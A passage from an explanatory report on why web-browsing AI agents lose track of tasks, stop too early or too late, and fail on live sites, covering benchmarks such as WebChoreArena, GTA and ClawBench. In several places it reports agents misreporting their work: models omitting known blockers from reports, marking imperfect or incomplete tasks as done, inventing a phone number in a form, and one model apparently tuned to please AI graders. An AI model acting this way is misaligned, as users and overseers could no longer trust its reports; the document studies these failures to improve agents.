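- **Wrong branch.** Both runs continue working, but the failed one takes a different action. For most agents this was usually opening the wrong item, which accounted for 33% to 79% of such cases. GUI-Owl went wrong while filtering in 31% of its cases, and Fara and UI-TARS each started another search in about 30%.
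- **Delayed final action.** The successful run finishes the task while the failed one carries on. GUI-Owl and Fara spent 48% of their extra actions moving between pages. OpenAI's agent spent 64% of them opening more items and 32% searching.
- **Premature final action.** The failed run finishes too soon. Agents most often skipped opening an item or moving to another page. The small models skipped a necessary search in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest agents.

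A delayed final action is the clearest sign that an agent has lost track of its task, because the agent could already finish but fails to detect this.

WebStep also varies the number of distractors, which are items that look right in the search results but differ in some detail, such as the seller, on their own page. When the number rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the others lost 26% to 49%. The tasks are fairly short, averaging 8 to 14 meaningful steps, and the sites never change unexpectedly. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about one task in seven under these conditions.

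### Tasks that strain memory

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao et al., 2025) tests memory more directly, with 532 tedious tasks on four of WebArena's sites. In some, the agent must collect a lot of information from a page, such as all the review scores in a product category. Others require a calculation, such as the total number of comments on a forum's top 40 posts. In a third type, the agent must remember information across several pages, for example by applying pricing rules from one page to an order on another.

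The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed with two different agents.

| Model | AgentOccam | BrowserGym agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 48.3 |

GPT-4o completed 42.8% of the original WebArena tasks. GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, came close to the human score of 50.2%, but that score is low. The eight students who set it sometimes missed instructions or miscounted because the tasks were complex and tedious.

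The BrowserGym agent writes down what it needs to remember at every step, while AgentOccam relies on summaries or on the model deciding to make a note. Miyai and colleagues credit this difference for the BrowserGym agent's better results on tasks with a lot to memorise. The gap was especially large on the 65 tasks that span several sites, where Claude Sonnet 4 completed 38.5% with the BrowserGym agent and 3.1% with AgentOccam. But the two agents differ in other ways, and with GPT-5 AgentOccam did better on the shopping and forum sites, so these results don't isolate the effect of note-taking. OpenHands, an agent with a terminal, a file editor and automatic compression of its history, completed only 33.1% of the tasks.

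### Subgoal lists with checks

A checklist can help keep an agent on course. Wang and colleagues built a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro first divides the task into subgoals. For a task about a to-do list on GitLab, these were to log in, open the list, review it and open the first item. At every step, the model reviews its actions and screenshots to determine which subgoals it has achieved, whether it has completed the current one, and what comes next. The results become a row of ones and zeros, such as [1, 1, 0, 0], which the harness adds to the model's input. If a required subgoal is still at zero, the model makes a new plan to reach it.

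The checklist raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on WebArena-Lite from 23.0% to 32.1%. The share of runs that got stuck fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, but the share that stopped with a wrong result rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. The gains were largest on GitLab (30.0% to 50.0%) and the shopping site (13.3% to 28.9%). On the forum, success fell from 31.6% to 26.3%, a difference of one task out of 19. Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. With a fixed budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens per step, success reached about 32.5%, but each step took more than 19 seconds. Letting the model decide how much to reason gave nearly the same success rate with less delay.

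Completing every subgoal on a checklist doesn't guarantee success. In a separate set of runs, 79% of those that completed every subgoal succeeded, and only 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal. The fraction of subgoals completed was a better indicator of success. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run has the higher fraction about 84% of the time.

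The wording of a subgoal also matters. In the Dutch oven example, the agent would tick "select light green" at step 12, and the tick would remain after the shop reset the colour. "The basket contains a light green pot" is a better subgoal because the agent can check it against the page at the end. The agent must look at the page to do this, though. In the GitLab example, the model marked "review the list" as done because its earlier reasoning had listed the items.

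### Structured records and lasting notes

A structured record keeps the requirements apart from what the agent has observed. For the second shop, it might look like this after step 14:

| Field | Required | Last observed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5.5 quarts | 5.5 quarts | 13 |
| Colour | Light green | White | 13 |
| Price | Lower of the two shops | $345, for white | 14 |

A simple program could compare the second and third columns and stop the agent from using the price. This works only if the agent reads the colour again after the page reloads. If it copies "light green" from its own earlier action instead, the record will look correct even though it is wrong.

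CUGA, an agent from IBM Research, uses a design of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe a system in which one part plans and another carries out the plan, while a persistent task ledger tracks variables and helps the agent repair plans that no longer work. IBM's error analysis found that CUGA still often failed on tasks of more than about ten steps because its subgoals stopped fitting together, it replanned poorly, or it drifted from the original aim.

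The best-controlled evidence on notes comes from AMBER, a system by Savadikar and colleagues. After choosing each action, the model writes a short note, which the harness appends to a list that the model can't edit or delete. The researchers compared this with a memory that the model rewrites at every step, keeping the model family, training method, page format and test the same. On WebArena-Lite, the permanent notes raised average success by 4.09 percentage points and a measure of reliability over five repeated runs by 4.8 points.

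Agents that rewrote their memory deleted facts they needed later. They also deleted feedback about failed actions, then repeated the same mistakes. Rewriting worked as well as permanent notes after the model was trained on much more expensive, carefully selected examples. The problem therefore seems to be that models have difficulty learning what to keep, not that a rewritten memory has too little room.

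AMBER's model writes each permanent note before it sees the result of its action, so a note can record an intention as if it were a fact. The note "Colour set to light green" would stay in the list after the reset, and the agent would need a later note to correct it. The list also keeps growing, although it stayed at a practical length on WebArena's tasks.

Notes should help more as a task goes on, and some evidence supports this. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that stores the task state and supplies it again in every later round. The researchers tested it on MemoryArena, a collection of tasks in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. In chains of six purchases, agents with Leto did 1.3 percentage points better than agents with no memory on the first purchase, and 7.3 points better on the last. In chains of search questions, Leto made no difference at the start but improved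 results by about 14 points by the eighth question. Another system, Letta, produced larger gains on shopping.

Even with Leto, agents completed only 18.3% of the chains across five kinds of task. Adding a memory system can also make an agent worse, since Leto was the only one tested that helped more often than it did harm in all five. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026), which uses the same test, suggests a possible reason. An agent has to keep track of a changing situation because each action can affect what is possible later, and a system designed only to recall facts may return one that is out of date.

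### Searchable history and subagents

A harness can store everything outside the model's input and let the model search it, rather than deciding in advance what to keep. OpenAI introduced a version of this with GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent. Codex previously relied on compaction, summarising a long session when the context window filled up. According to OpenAI, each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. Astra can instead keep notes across successive context windows and search the earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes.

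OpenAI presented the feature for long coding sessions and released it as an experimental option. The announcement doesn't compare results with and without the feature, and its description of the feature doesn't mention browser tasks. A similar tool could help a browser agent find the first shop's price again, but a search would return the page as it was when the agent loaded it, and the price or stock might have changed since then. The agent also needs some sign that information is missing before it searches, and after step 20 in the Dutch oven example it has none.

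Chung, Zhang and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require a request from the model. Before each step, a separate call reads the whole history and summarises whatever is relevant to the current task, and the harness adds this summary to the input. With 150,000 tokens of history, this modestly improved the results of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a few runs, the summary contained the right information but the agent still continued with an unrelated task.

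Subagents divide the work among several model calls, each with its own context. One subagent could look up the pot at each shop and report back to a main agent, which would receive two short reports instead of the pages. The page-reading call in Gaur and Lane's design works similarly, though they haven't tested it. Jang and colleagues suggested a similar division for the stadium trip. Using subagents should keep irrelevant pages from obscuring the main agent's goal, but each report is another summary. If the second subagent returns "$345" without the colour, the main agent can't notice the error. Asking for the size, colour, price and stock in fixed fields would reduce this risk.

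### Is a longer context enough?

If agents lose information because harnesses discard or compress it, the simplest remedy is to keep everything. Recent models make this more plausible than it was in 2025. MRCR v2 tests whether a model can pick out one of eight similar items in a very long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with up to a million, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% at the same lengths. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better at taking in new requirements during a task. Earlier models sometimes treated them as a new goal and lost track of the original request. The four models that Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested are much older, so a current model would probably lose less information in their experiment.

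However, retrieving a fact on request is easier than noticing that it matters. MRCR prompts specify what to look for, while a browser agent has to realise unprompted that a page from 30 steps ago contradicts its plan. Chung, Zhang and colleagues found that 21% to 43% of runs, depending on the model, returned to the right website but still failed.

Gaur and Lane also cite AgentFold, an agent that condenses its own history, as evidence that agents get confused for reasons other than context length. About 20% of its long tasks hit a limit of 100 turns even though its context held only around 7,000 tokens. But the context was short because AgentFold had compressed its history, so some of those runs may have failed because of what the compression removed.

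Keeping everything also takes a lot of computation on long tasks. In the Dutch oven task, it would at least preserve the page from step 13, where white is selected. But it would also preserve the note from step 12 that the colour is light green, and the agent would still have to notice that the two disagree.

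## Knowing when the task is finished

At every step, the model can end the run instead of taking another action. Websites rarely help with this decision. The second shop's basket page can show that there is a pot in the basket, but the shop has no record of the first shop's price or the colour the user wanted. The agent has to compare the request with what it believes it has done, and then declare success, carry on or give up.

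An agent should stop when it believes it has met every requirement in the request, but the user needs it to have actually met them all. This mismatch can lead to three errors.

| Error | How it arises | Example with the Dutch oven |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing with parts missing | The agent stops before B covers R, or has forgotten part of R | It buys from the first shop without visiting the second |
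| Carrying on after success | D covers R, but B does not | The basket counter is slow to change, so the agent presses the button again and adds a second pot |
| Reporting success that did not happen | B includes something that is not in D | The basket contains a white pot, and the agent reports a light green one |

Giving up can be the right decision. If neither shop sells the pot in light green, the agent should tell the user. But an agent whose search failed because the harness never pressed Enter might reach the same conclusion, and its report would look just as reasonable.

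An agent that needs more proof before it stops will leave fewer parts of a task unfinished, but it will also take more steps after the task is complete. Both problems appeared in the Odysseys tests, where Opus 4.6 often researched until it ran out of steps and GPT-5.4 often quit after a few.

### More answers, and more wrong answers

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is the most detailed study of stopping errors. It uses 1,679 questions with several parts that have to be answered from different pages, such as finding the submission deadline for every track of a conference. People checked 350 of the questions, and a program rebuilt the other 1,329 from older datasets and checked every link on the live web.

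The agents were small. They used one tool to search and another to fetch pages as text, and did not click through pages. The researchers trained three versions of WebExplorer-8B, an open model for web research, on different mixes of hand-checked and rebuilt questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and learns from the attempts that score best. The table shows the results on 150 new questions, with a limit of 16 rounds and 16,000 tokens of context. The last column is the second divided by the first.

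| Agent | Gave a final answer | Answer fully correct | Share of final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer-8B before training | 50.7% | 22.0% | 43% |
| Trained on hand-checked questions | 88.7% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Trained on an even mix | 91.3% | 30.7% | 34% |
| Trained mostly on rebuilt questions | 96.0% | 33.3% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no extra training | 99.3% | 28.0% | 28% |

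Training increased the number of correct answers the agents gave, but made each answer less likely to be right. Before training, the model answered 76 questions and got 43 wrong. The version trained mostly on rebuilt questions answered 144 and got 94 wrong, a gain of 17 correct answers and 51 incorrect ones. On the 50 hand-checked test questions, which were harder, it answered 92% and got 14% fully right. GPT-4.1-mini judged all the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones on 48 of 50 samples.

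The researchers also wrote rules to detect three kinds of failure in a trajectory and described what tends to trigger each kind. The last two columns count the wrong runs that fit each rule, and a run can fit more than one.

| Failure | Trigger | Detection rule | Before training (117 wrong runs) | Trained mostly on rebuilt questions (100 wrong runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | The page words a fact differently from the question | Five or more similar searches in a row that return nothing new | 36 | 25 |
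| Early stop | A "list all" question with at least four items on different pages | A final answer in the first half of the allowed rounds, with under 60% of the items | 16 | 39 |
| Synthesis collapse | An answer in the form of a table with several rows | The agent retrieved at least 80% of the relevant facts, but its answer scored poorly | 8 | 18 |

The study's closest examples of agents carrying on after success are search loops. One question asked which editorial roles two computer scientists held at the VLDB Journal, a database publication, in each year from 2010 to 2015. One agent spent rounds 7 to 12 on variations of the same search, which kept returning a page it had already retrieved in round 3. Another agent repeatedly found that one of the scientists was founding editor-in-chief of PVLDB, but answered "not found" for all six years. The researchers count this as a failure to use the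 evidence. That is debatable, because PVLDB and the VLDB Journal are separate publications and the agent may have had good reason to keep looking. An agent has to decide what would count as an answer before it can decide when to stop.

In an early stop, the agent answers with what it has found instead of searching further. When asked for every Angry Birds animated series released between 2022 and 2024, one agent stopped after five rounds and another after seven, each with the same two of the seven items. The trained agents typically used only seven or eight of their 16 rounds, so a shortage of rounds does not explain this. A larger context window did not help either. With 64,000 tokens, the version trained mostly on rebuilt questions answered 99.3% of the questions but got slightly fewer right than it had with the smaller window (32.0%), and its early stops rose to 50 of 102 wrong runs.

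The training reward helps explain the habit. It was

R = R_correct + 0.3 R_format + 0.5 R_process,

where the last two terms reward a well-formed answer and productive use of the tools. Both incomplete Angry Birds answers earned 1.58 out of a possible 1.8, so finding the missing series could have added no more than 0.22. On another question, a completely wrong answer still earned 0.8. The researchers suggest cutting the two extra terms to 0.1 or less and paying the process term only when some of the answer is correct, though the model would then get less feedback to learn from.

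Synthesis collapse occurs when an agent researches a task well but then reports its findings incorrectly. An agent looking for the deadlines of a 2002 software engineering conference found 25 September for technical papers, 18 September for panels, 6 January for the doctoral symposium and 21 October for workshops, but then wrote 21 October for all eight tracks.

These are 8-billion-parameter models, far behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current browser agents. But any training that rewards answers for looking finished will encourage agents to produce them.

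### Answering from half the evidence

An agent can also stop before it has reached every page it needs. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GTA* with automatically generated tasks. Their software crawls a website, records which pages link to which, and uses a language model to write questions that need facts from at least two pages. One task is to find the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher customer rating. Because each task comes with a known route through the site, the researchers can check whether an agent visited every page it needed.

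One study tested two agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 5,000 tasks within single sites and 600 that span two. Success on single-site tasks was often below 20% to 30%. On two-site tasks, it ranged from 4.2% for Drugs.com with CVS Health to 12.5% for Mayo Clinic with WebMD. People completed 85%. That may be close to the maximum, since annotators confirmed only 87% of the reference answers in a sample of 100.

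Huang and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen failed tasks. In 90% of them, the agent had not reached every required page. In 40% it stopped early, and in 40% it relied too much on the site's search box instead of following links. These categories overlap, and in at least 30 of the 40 early stops, the agent must also have missed a required page. Early stopping was especially common in tasks that required a sum or comparison, where the agent answered after finding only one figure.

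Outside a test, nobody gives the agent a list of the pages it must visit before answering. It has to infer from the request that finding two prices requires opening two product pages, and then detect that it has opened only one. GPT-4o is long obsolete, and newer models do far better on these lookup tasks, as the later Odysseys results show.

### What is known about the newest models

There is less evidence on stopping errors in the models of late 2026, and little of it comes from browsers. The best evidence is the office study by Artificial Analysis, in which agents reported imperfect work as finished, without mentioning limitations, in 349 of 400 cases. The agents may simply have failed to detect their mistakes.

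OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has a section on a different problem, "blocker deception". A blocker is an obstacle that stops an agent from finishing, such as a login page it can't get past. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), relays OpenAI's summary of the safety results, which says that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In the terms used above, B is correct but the report doesn't match it. Reminding such an agent to check its work would not help, because it has already found the problem. The summary doesn't show how often this happens, or whether it happens in a browser.

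*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports related complaints from early testers, who described unproductive loops, work that the models abandoned too soon, and summaries that were hard to follow. One coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that some reviewers had probably missed substantial changes the company made in the last three to four days before launch, but he acknowledged that the models' ease of use still needed work.

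The complaints don't seem to be about clicking. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that Theo Browne, one of the harshest testers, called the launch OpenAI's worst ever but praised Astra's computer use as absurdly strong. These are a few people's impressions, mostly of coding, and some are of versions that OpenAI changed before release. They are a reason to test whether the new models stop at the right time on web tasks, but they can't replace those tests.

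### Checking the page before stopping

The simplest safeguard is a final checklist. The agent rereads the original request, lists its requirements, opens the page that shows the current result and writes down what it finds for each one. For the Dutch oven, it would open the basket and record "5.5 quarts, white, $345", and the colour would fail the check. As with the structured record, it has to read these values from the page again instead of copying them from its notes.

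Even checking the page again can mislead an agent if the page shows a change that the site hasn't saved. In the Steam example, the two options would have looked switched off although Gemini 3 Pro never saved the changes, so a check of the visible page would have passed. The agent would have had to reload the page to see that nothing had changed. To confirm an order, the agent can check the account's order history, which is much safer than pressing the order button again.

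A checklist works best when the request fixes the number of answers. The question about editorial roles covers two people and six years, so a program could block a final answer until all 12 boxes contain either a role or a record of where the agent looked. The Wisconsin researchers recommend this kind of rule, which they call coverage-gated stopping, but they haven't tested it. It would help less with the Angry Birds question, because the number of items, seven, isn't given in the request. The agent could look for an official list, or stop once several different searches turn up nothing new. With the second method, the agent stops too early if the searches are too alike, and keeps searching in a loop if it never decides that it has enough.

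The researchers also recommend attaching evidence to each claim in the answer. If every deadline had to come with the sentence that supports it, an agent could not easily give 21 October for technical papers when the page gives 25 September. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears on a page the agent opened. This should reduce unsupported additions, which were common. By the study's scoring, only 41% to 44% of the elements in the trained agents' answers were right. But checking quotes can't reveal an item the agent never found, and a real quote can be attached to the wrong claim. For example, "$345" does appear on the second shop's page, but as the price of the white pot.

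### Why a second opinion can repeat the mistake

A separate verifier is another model call that receives the request and some record of the run, and decides whether the agent may stop. Suppose an agent tries to stop in 100 runs and has the right result in 60. The verifier catches 80% of the wrong results and rejects 10% of the right ones. It accepts 54 right results and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted result is right 87% of the time, up from 60%. It also sends six finished tasks back to the agent as incomplete, and the agent can then repeat a step it has already done, such as adding an item to the shopping basket.

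That calculation assumes that the verifier catches every kind of error equally well. If 20 of the 40 wrong results instead come from a misreading that the verifier shares, it accepts all 20. It catches 16 of the other 20, so it accepts 24 wrong results in total, and only 69% of the results it accepts are right.

Suppose the first shop charges $349 for the pot and the second charges $354, but the agent reads the second price as $345. It puts the second shop's pot in the basket and reports that it chose the cheaper one. Whether the verifier detects the error depends mainly on the information it receives.

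| Verifier's input | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent's report | It confirms that $345 is less than $349 and accepts |
| The same screenshot, read by the same model | It probably reads $345 again and accepts |
| The same screenshot, read by a different model | It may read $354, unless the harness has shrunk the image until the digits blur |
| The price as text from the DOM | It reads $354, finds the first shop cheaper and rejects |

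A verifier that sees only the agent's report can check only the agent's arithmetic, which was never wrong. If the verifier uses the same model and the same screenshot as the agent, it repeats the process that produced the error. The office study suggests this is a real danger, because some models got the same items wrong on every attempt. Using a different model helps if it has different weaknesses, and adding a different source of evidence, such as the page's text, can help even when the model is the same.

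Text is not always the better source, since a DOM can contain an old price or a misleading label. A verifier also has to find the right element in the DOM, and Han's text-checking tool for WebFovea was weak at this. A disagreement between two sources is still useful because it gives the agent a reason to look again.

An agent may also learn to satisfy the verifier instead of the user. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and that it often extends a task beyond what the user wanted. This is one person's judgement, but it is a good reason to give a verifier the pages themselves rather than the agent's account of them. The same model might make a good verifier of other agents' work, because early testers praised it for spotting problems that other models had missed.

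An agent that misreads the request can't discover the mistake by checking web pages. If the user wanted the pot that was cheaper with delivery included, and both the agent and the verifier compare prices without delivery, they may choose the wrong pot even if every price they check is accurate. Only the user can clarify what they meant, so the agent should ask, preferably before filling the basket. It should also ask when it can't meet every requirement, for example if the light green pot costs $395 and the white one $345.

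Asking the user also has limits. An agent that asks about everything saves the user little work, and it won't ask about a price it has misread but is sure of. It also matters what information the agent gives the user. If it asks "Shall I keep the 5.5-quart pot at $345?", the user will probably agree, because the question leaves out the colour. A picture of the basket would give the user a chance to notice that the pot is white.

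## What live websites add

Researchers who host their own test shopping site can reset it after every run, so each agent finds the same pages, prices and stock. A live one changes between visits, shows notices that cover its products, and has measures to block bots. If an agent orders the wrong item on a live site, somebody has to cancel the order or return the item.

### Banners and pop-ups

A consent banner asks visitors to accept or refuse tracking cookies, and it often blocks the page until they answer. A screenshot shows the banner in front of the page, but in a text observation its buttons are a few lines in a long list, which may not show that the agent has to deal with them first. If the agent tries to click "Add to basket" anyway, the click lands on the banner and the basket stays empty. Newsletter offers and chat windows cause similar errors. They can also open after the harness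 has taken the screenshot, while the model is still choosing an action.

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks that people chose themselves. Participants recruited online were each asked to submit a task, and two of five models, picked at random, attempted it on the open web. The participant then voted for the better attempt and marked individual steps as right or wrong. This gave 109 usable tasks from 98 people. Participants' comments pointed to several recurring problems, and the study examined three: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and agents that went straight to a website when a search might have found an easier one.

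To test how agents handle banners, the researchers wrote 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed their agents a privacy notice. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models that can't process images, never detected the notice, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. Anupam and colleagues say that R1 misleads its users. This criticism may be partly unfair, because R1 received a list of the page's elements and could perhaps read the headlines behind the notice. Missing the notice would be more serious on a task that needs a click. o4-mini and Llama 4 closed the notice most often.

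R1 ranked first in the votes on the original 109 tasks, but each pair of models was compared only about 11 times. When new people judged 25 of the comparisons, their majority verdict matched the original vote 63% of the time, and 100% of the time when ties were excluded. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Logins, CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A login page requires a password and sometimes a code sent to the user's phone. Unless the user has stored the password with the agent or takes over, the agent can't log in. It may then open a new account that the user doesn't want. An agent that does log in may stop there, as if logging in were the whole task.

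A CAPTCHA appears as a picture puzzle or a button to hold down, and its parts may be missing from the DOM's list of clickable elements. Other checks run in the background. If a site classifies its visitor as a program, it may send an "access denied" message or a nearly empty page. An agent that mistakes this response for a slow connection will reload the page repeatedly. If it mistakes the response for the real page, it may report that a shop doesn't sell the product it was asked to find.

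In one ClawBench run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model GLM-5 had to find a one-bedroom flat in Toronto on Zillow and apply to rent it. Zillow asked it to prove it was human. GLM-5 identified the obstacle correctly and tried repeatedly to get past it, then went to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped without applying for a flat. Anupam and colleagues tested agents on 220 tasks about Expedia, which reliably showed them a CAPTCHA, and found that Claude 3.7 switched to a different website much more often than the other models. A hotel price from another site may still help the user, but only if the agent reports where it came from.

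### Pages that load late or change between visits

Many harnesses wait for a page to load before they record it, but a page can finish loading while its scripts are still fetching the search results. The agent then sees an empty list or grey placeholder boxes and may conclude that the shop has no such pot. If an advert appears late and pushes the page down, a click aimed at "5.5 quarts" can land on "4.5 quarts". When a request fails, the agent sees an error page and must decide whether to wait, reload or give up.

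Kara, Faisal and Nath, in *WAREX*, added network problems, server problems and the unexpected or malicious pop-ups that can follow an attack on a site to three existing benchmarks, WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL (a set of simulated copies of real websites). Success rates dropped significantly. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is better evidence of how unreliable pages affect agents than a comparison between a test site and a live one, where the tasks differ too. But the size of the drop depends on how often the researchers inject a fault, so it doesn't predict how often an agent will fail on an ordinary home connection.

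Many sites choose the language, currency and products based on the visitor's location. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers in another country may see a different shop than its user would, with prices in the wrong currency and a consent banner the user never gets. Sites also test different layouts on random groups of visitors, so the checkout button may be above the basket on one attempt and below it on the next. Two attempts can end differently even if the model makes the same choices, and an agent that follows a recorded route may click on an empty space.

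Prices and stock can change during a single task. Suppose the agent notes a price of $380 at the first shop and returns 30 steps later to find the pot at $399, or sold out. Its notes still contain the old price, and unless it reads the price again, it will compare the two shops using prices from different times. A shop may also remove a sold-out item from the basket and show a small notice that the agent scrolls past on its way to the checkout.

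### Forms and actions that can't be undone

Forms on live sites check what the visitor enters, and sites accept different formats for phone numbers, postcodes and dates. When a site rejects a submission, the agent may see what looks like the same page, because the red error message is next to a field outside the screenshot. If the agent misses the message, it presses the button again and gets the same result.

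A required field can also lead an agent to invent an answer. In a ClawBench run on the website of the charity Make-A-Wish, the agent entered a phone number that wasn't in the user's details. The site could check only that the number had the right format, and the judge passed the run.

Mistakes in orders, applications and messages are harder to repair than mistakes in a search. The main danger is that the agent may not know whether the site has received them. If it presses "Place order" and the confirmation page doesn't load, the order may or may not exist. The agent could order the item twice if it presses again, or fail to order it at all if it stops. It should first check the order history or look for a confirmation email, though it may not be able to check email if the task limits it to one website.

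### How ClawBench tests real submissions safely

ClawBench exposes agents to all these obstacles at once. Its 153 state-changing tasks run on 144 live platforms and include purchases, bookings, reviews and job applications. Participants named websites they use regularly and suggested tasks. Annotators turned the suggestions into instructions with a starting address and any personal details or files the agent would need. They rejected tasks that only involve looking something up, that always require a phone code or an identity document, or that would have lasting effects the researchers couldn't stop at a single point.

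The test works as follows:

1. A person completes the task, and an annotator identifies the final request, which is the message from the browser that would place the order or send the application.
2. During the agent's run, a browser extension and a monitoring program watch every outgoing request.
3. When a request matches the final one, the program saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. Everything else goes through, so the agent still deals with the real pages.
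4. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's run and the saved request with the person's run, and passes or fails it.

The program blocked the final request in every human run and didn't block any ordinary navigation. The agents also sent 177,687 other requests of the types that can change data on a server. Only 464 of them contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and the researchers found none that had placed an order or completed a similar action.

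A run can also pass without a final request if something stops the agent at an allowed point after it has done everything else. The eight models' success rates add up to 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but the program caught a final request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 passes, almost half, depend on the judge's reading of the run.

The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's, but for GPT-5.4 they agreed only on failures. According to the published percentages, the judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time. Both found few successes, so GPT-5.4's low score is credible, but nobody can be sure which tasks it completed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and the reviewer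 passed 53, including 47 that both passed.

### What the eight models achieved

All the models used the same harness, OpenClaw, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. A tool call is one command to the browser, such as a click. The time-limit column shows the share of runs that reached 30 minutes without passing.

| Model | Tasks completed | Median tool calls | Reached the time limit | Average cost per task |
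|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% | $0.11 |

All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. People took a median of under four and a half minutes per task. The models' results varied widely by subject. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job searches.

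Failed runs were often longer than successful ones. Among runs that got under way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, compared with 45 and 74 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some agents kept retrying a bot check or rereading the same page, so more attempts of the same kind would not have helped them. But when runs that stopped almost at once are included, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures took less time than its successes.

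Zhang and colleagues read through 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures. Some runs had more than one problem.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot detection | 8 | A background check on Zotero rejected the browser |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 | A car listing on AutoTrader stayed partly filled in |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | The agent logged in to Instacart and never reached the checkout |
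| Wrong version of a product | 4 | One 20-piece box of chicken nuggets on DoorDash, where the person had ordered two 10-piece boxes |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 | 1,204 actions on Airbnb |
| Invented details | 2 | The phone number on Make-A-Wish |

The DoorDash example shows a weakness in judging an agent against a human run. The task asked for 20 pieces in one item, so the agent's choice seems right. The run still failed because its final request didn't identify the basket and would not have placed an order. The agent had already declared both items correct.

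Six of the eight models had many failures in which they stopped at the last stage, with only a button such as "Submit" or "Confirm" left to click. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation, but the word doesn't fit every case. In a purchase from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket and began to fill in the delivery address, but the record ends after 173 seconds, in the middle of the street name. That looks more like an interrupted run than reluctance to order.

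### How much the harness and the blocks explain

GPT-5.4's 6.5% is a poor measure of how well the model can use a website. Its median run made four tool calls and sent no requests to any site, so in at least half its runs it seems never to have loaded a page. The agent simply exited in 85 of the 153 runs. With other harnesses, the same model completed a third of the tasks in Odysseys and over 90% of those in Online-Mind2Web. OpenClaw can't be the only cause of the low score, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a third of the tasks with it, but a shared harness can suit one model much better than another.

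A task on the scheduling site Doodle shows how the model and the harness interact. The agent had to create a poll with four possible meeting times. Qwen 3.5 did so in 40 turns. GPT-5.4 couldn't operate the grid of time slots, tried about a dozen scripts instead, and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash kept sending variations of a badly formed command until time ran out. The harness rejected the command for the same reason in 125 of the model's 163 turns. The model made the error, but a harness that limited repeated commands, as Han's did for WebFovea, might have stopped the loop.

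Bot detection accounts for a substantial minority of the failures. It appeared in 8 of the 26 failed runs in the sample. If the same share applied to all 102 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, bot detection would have blocked about 31 tasks, and the model would have completed 51 of the other 122, or 42%. Excluding login and sign-up problems as well would raise this to about 50%. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that the best model in the test would still have failed about half the tasks on sites it could access.

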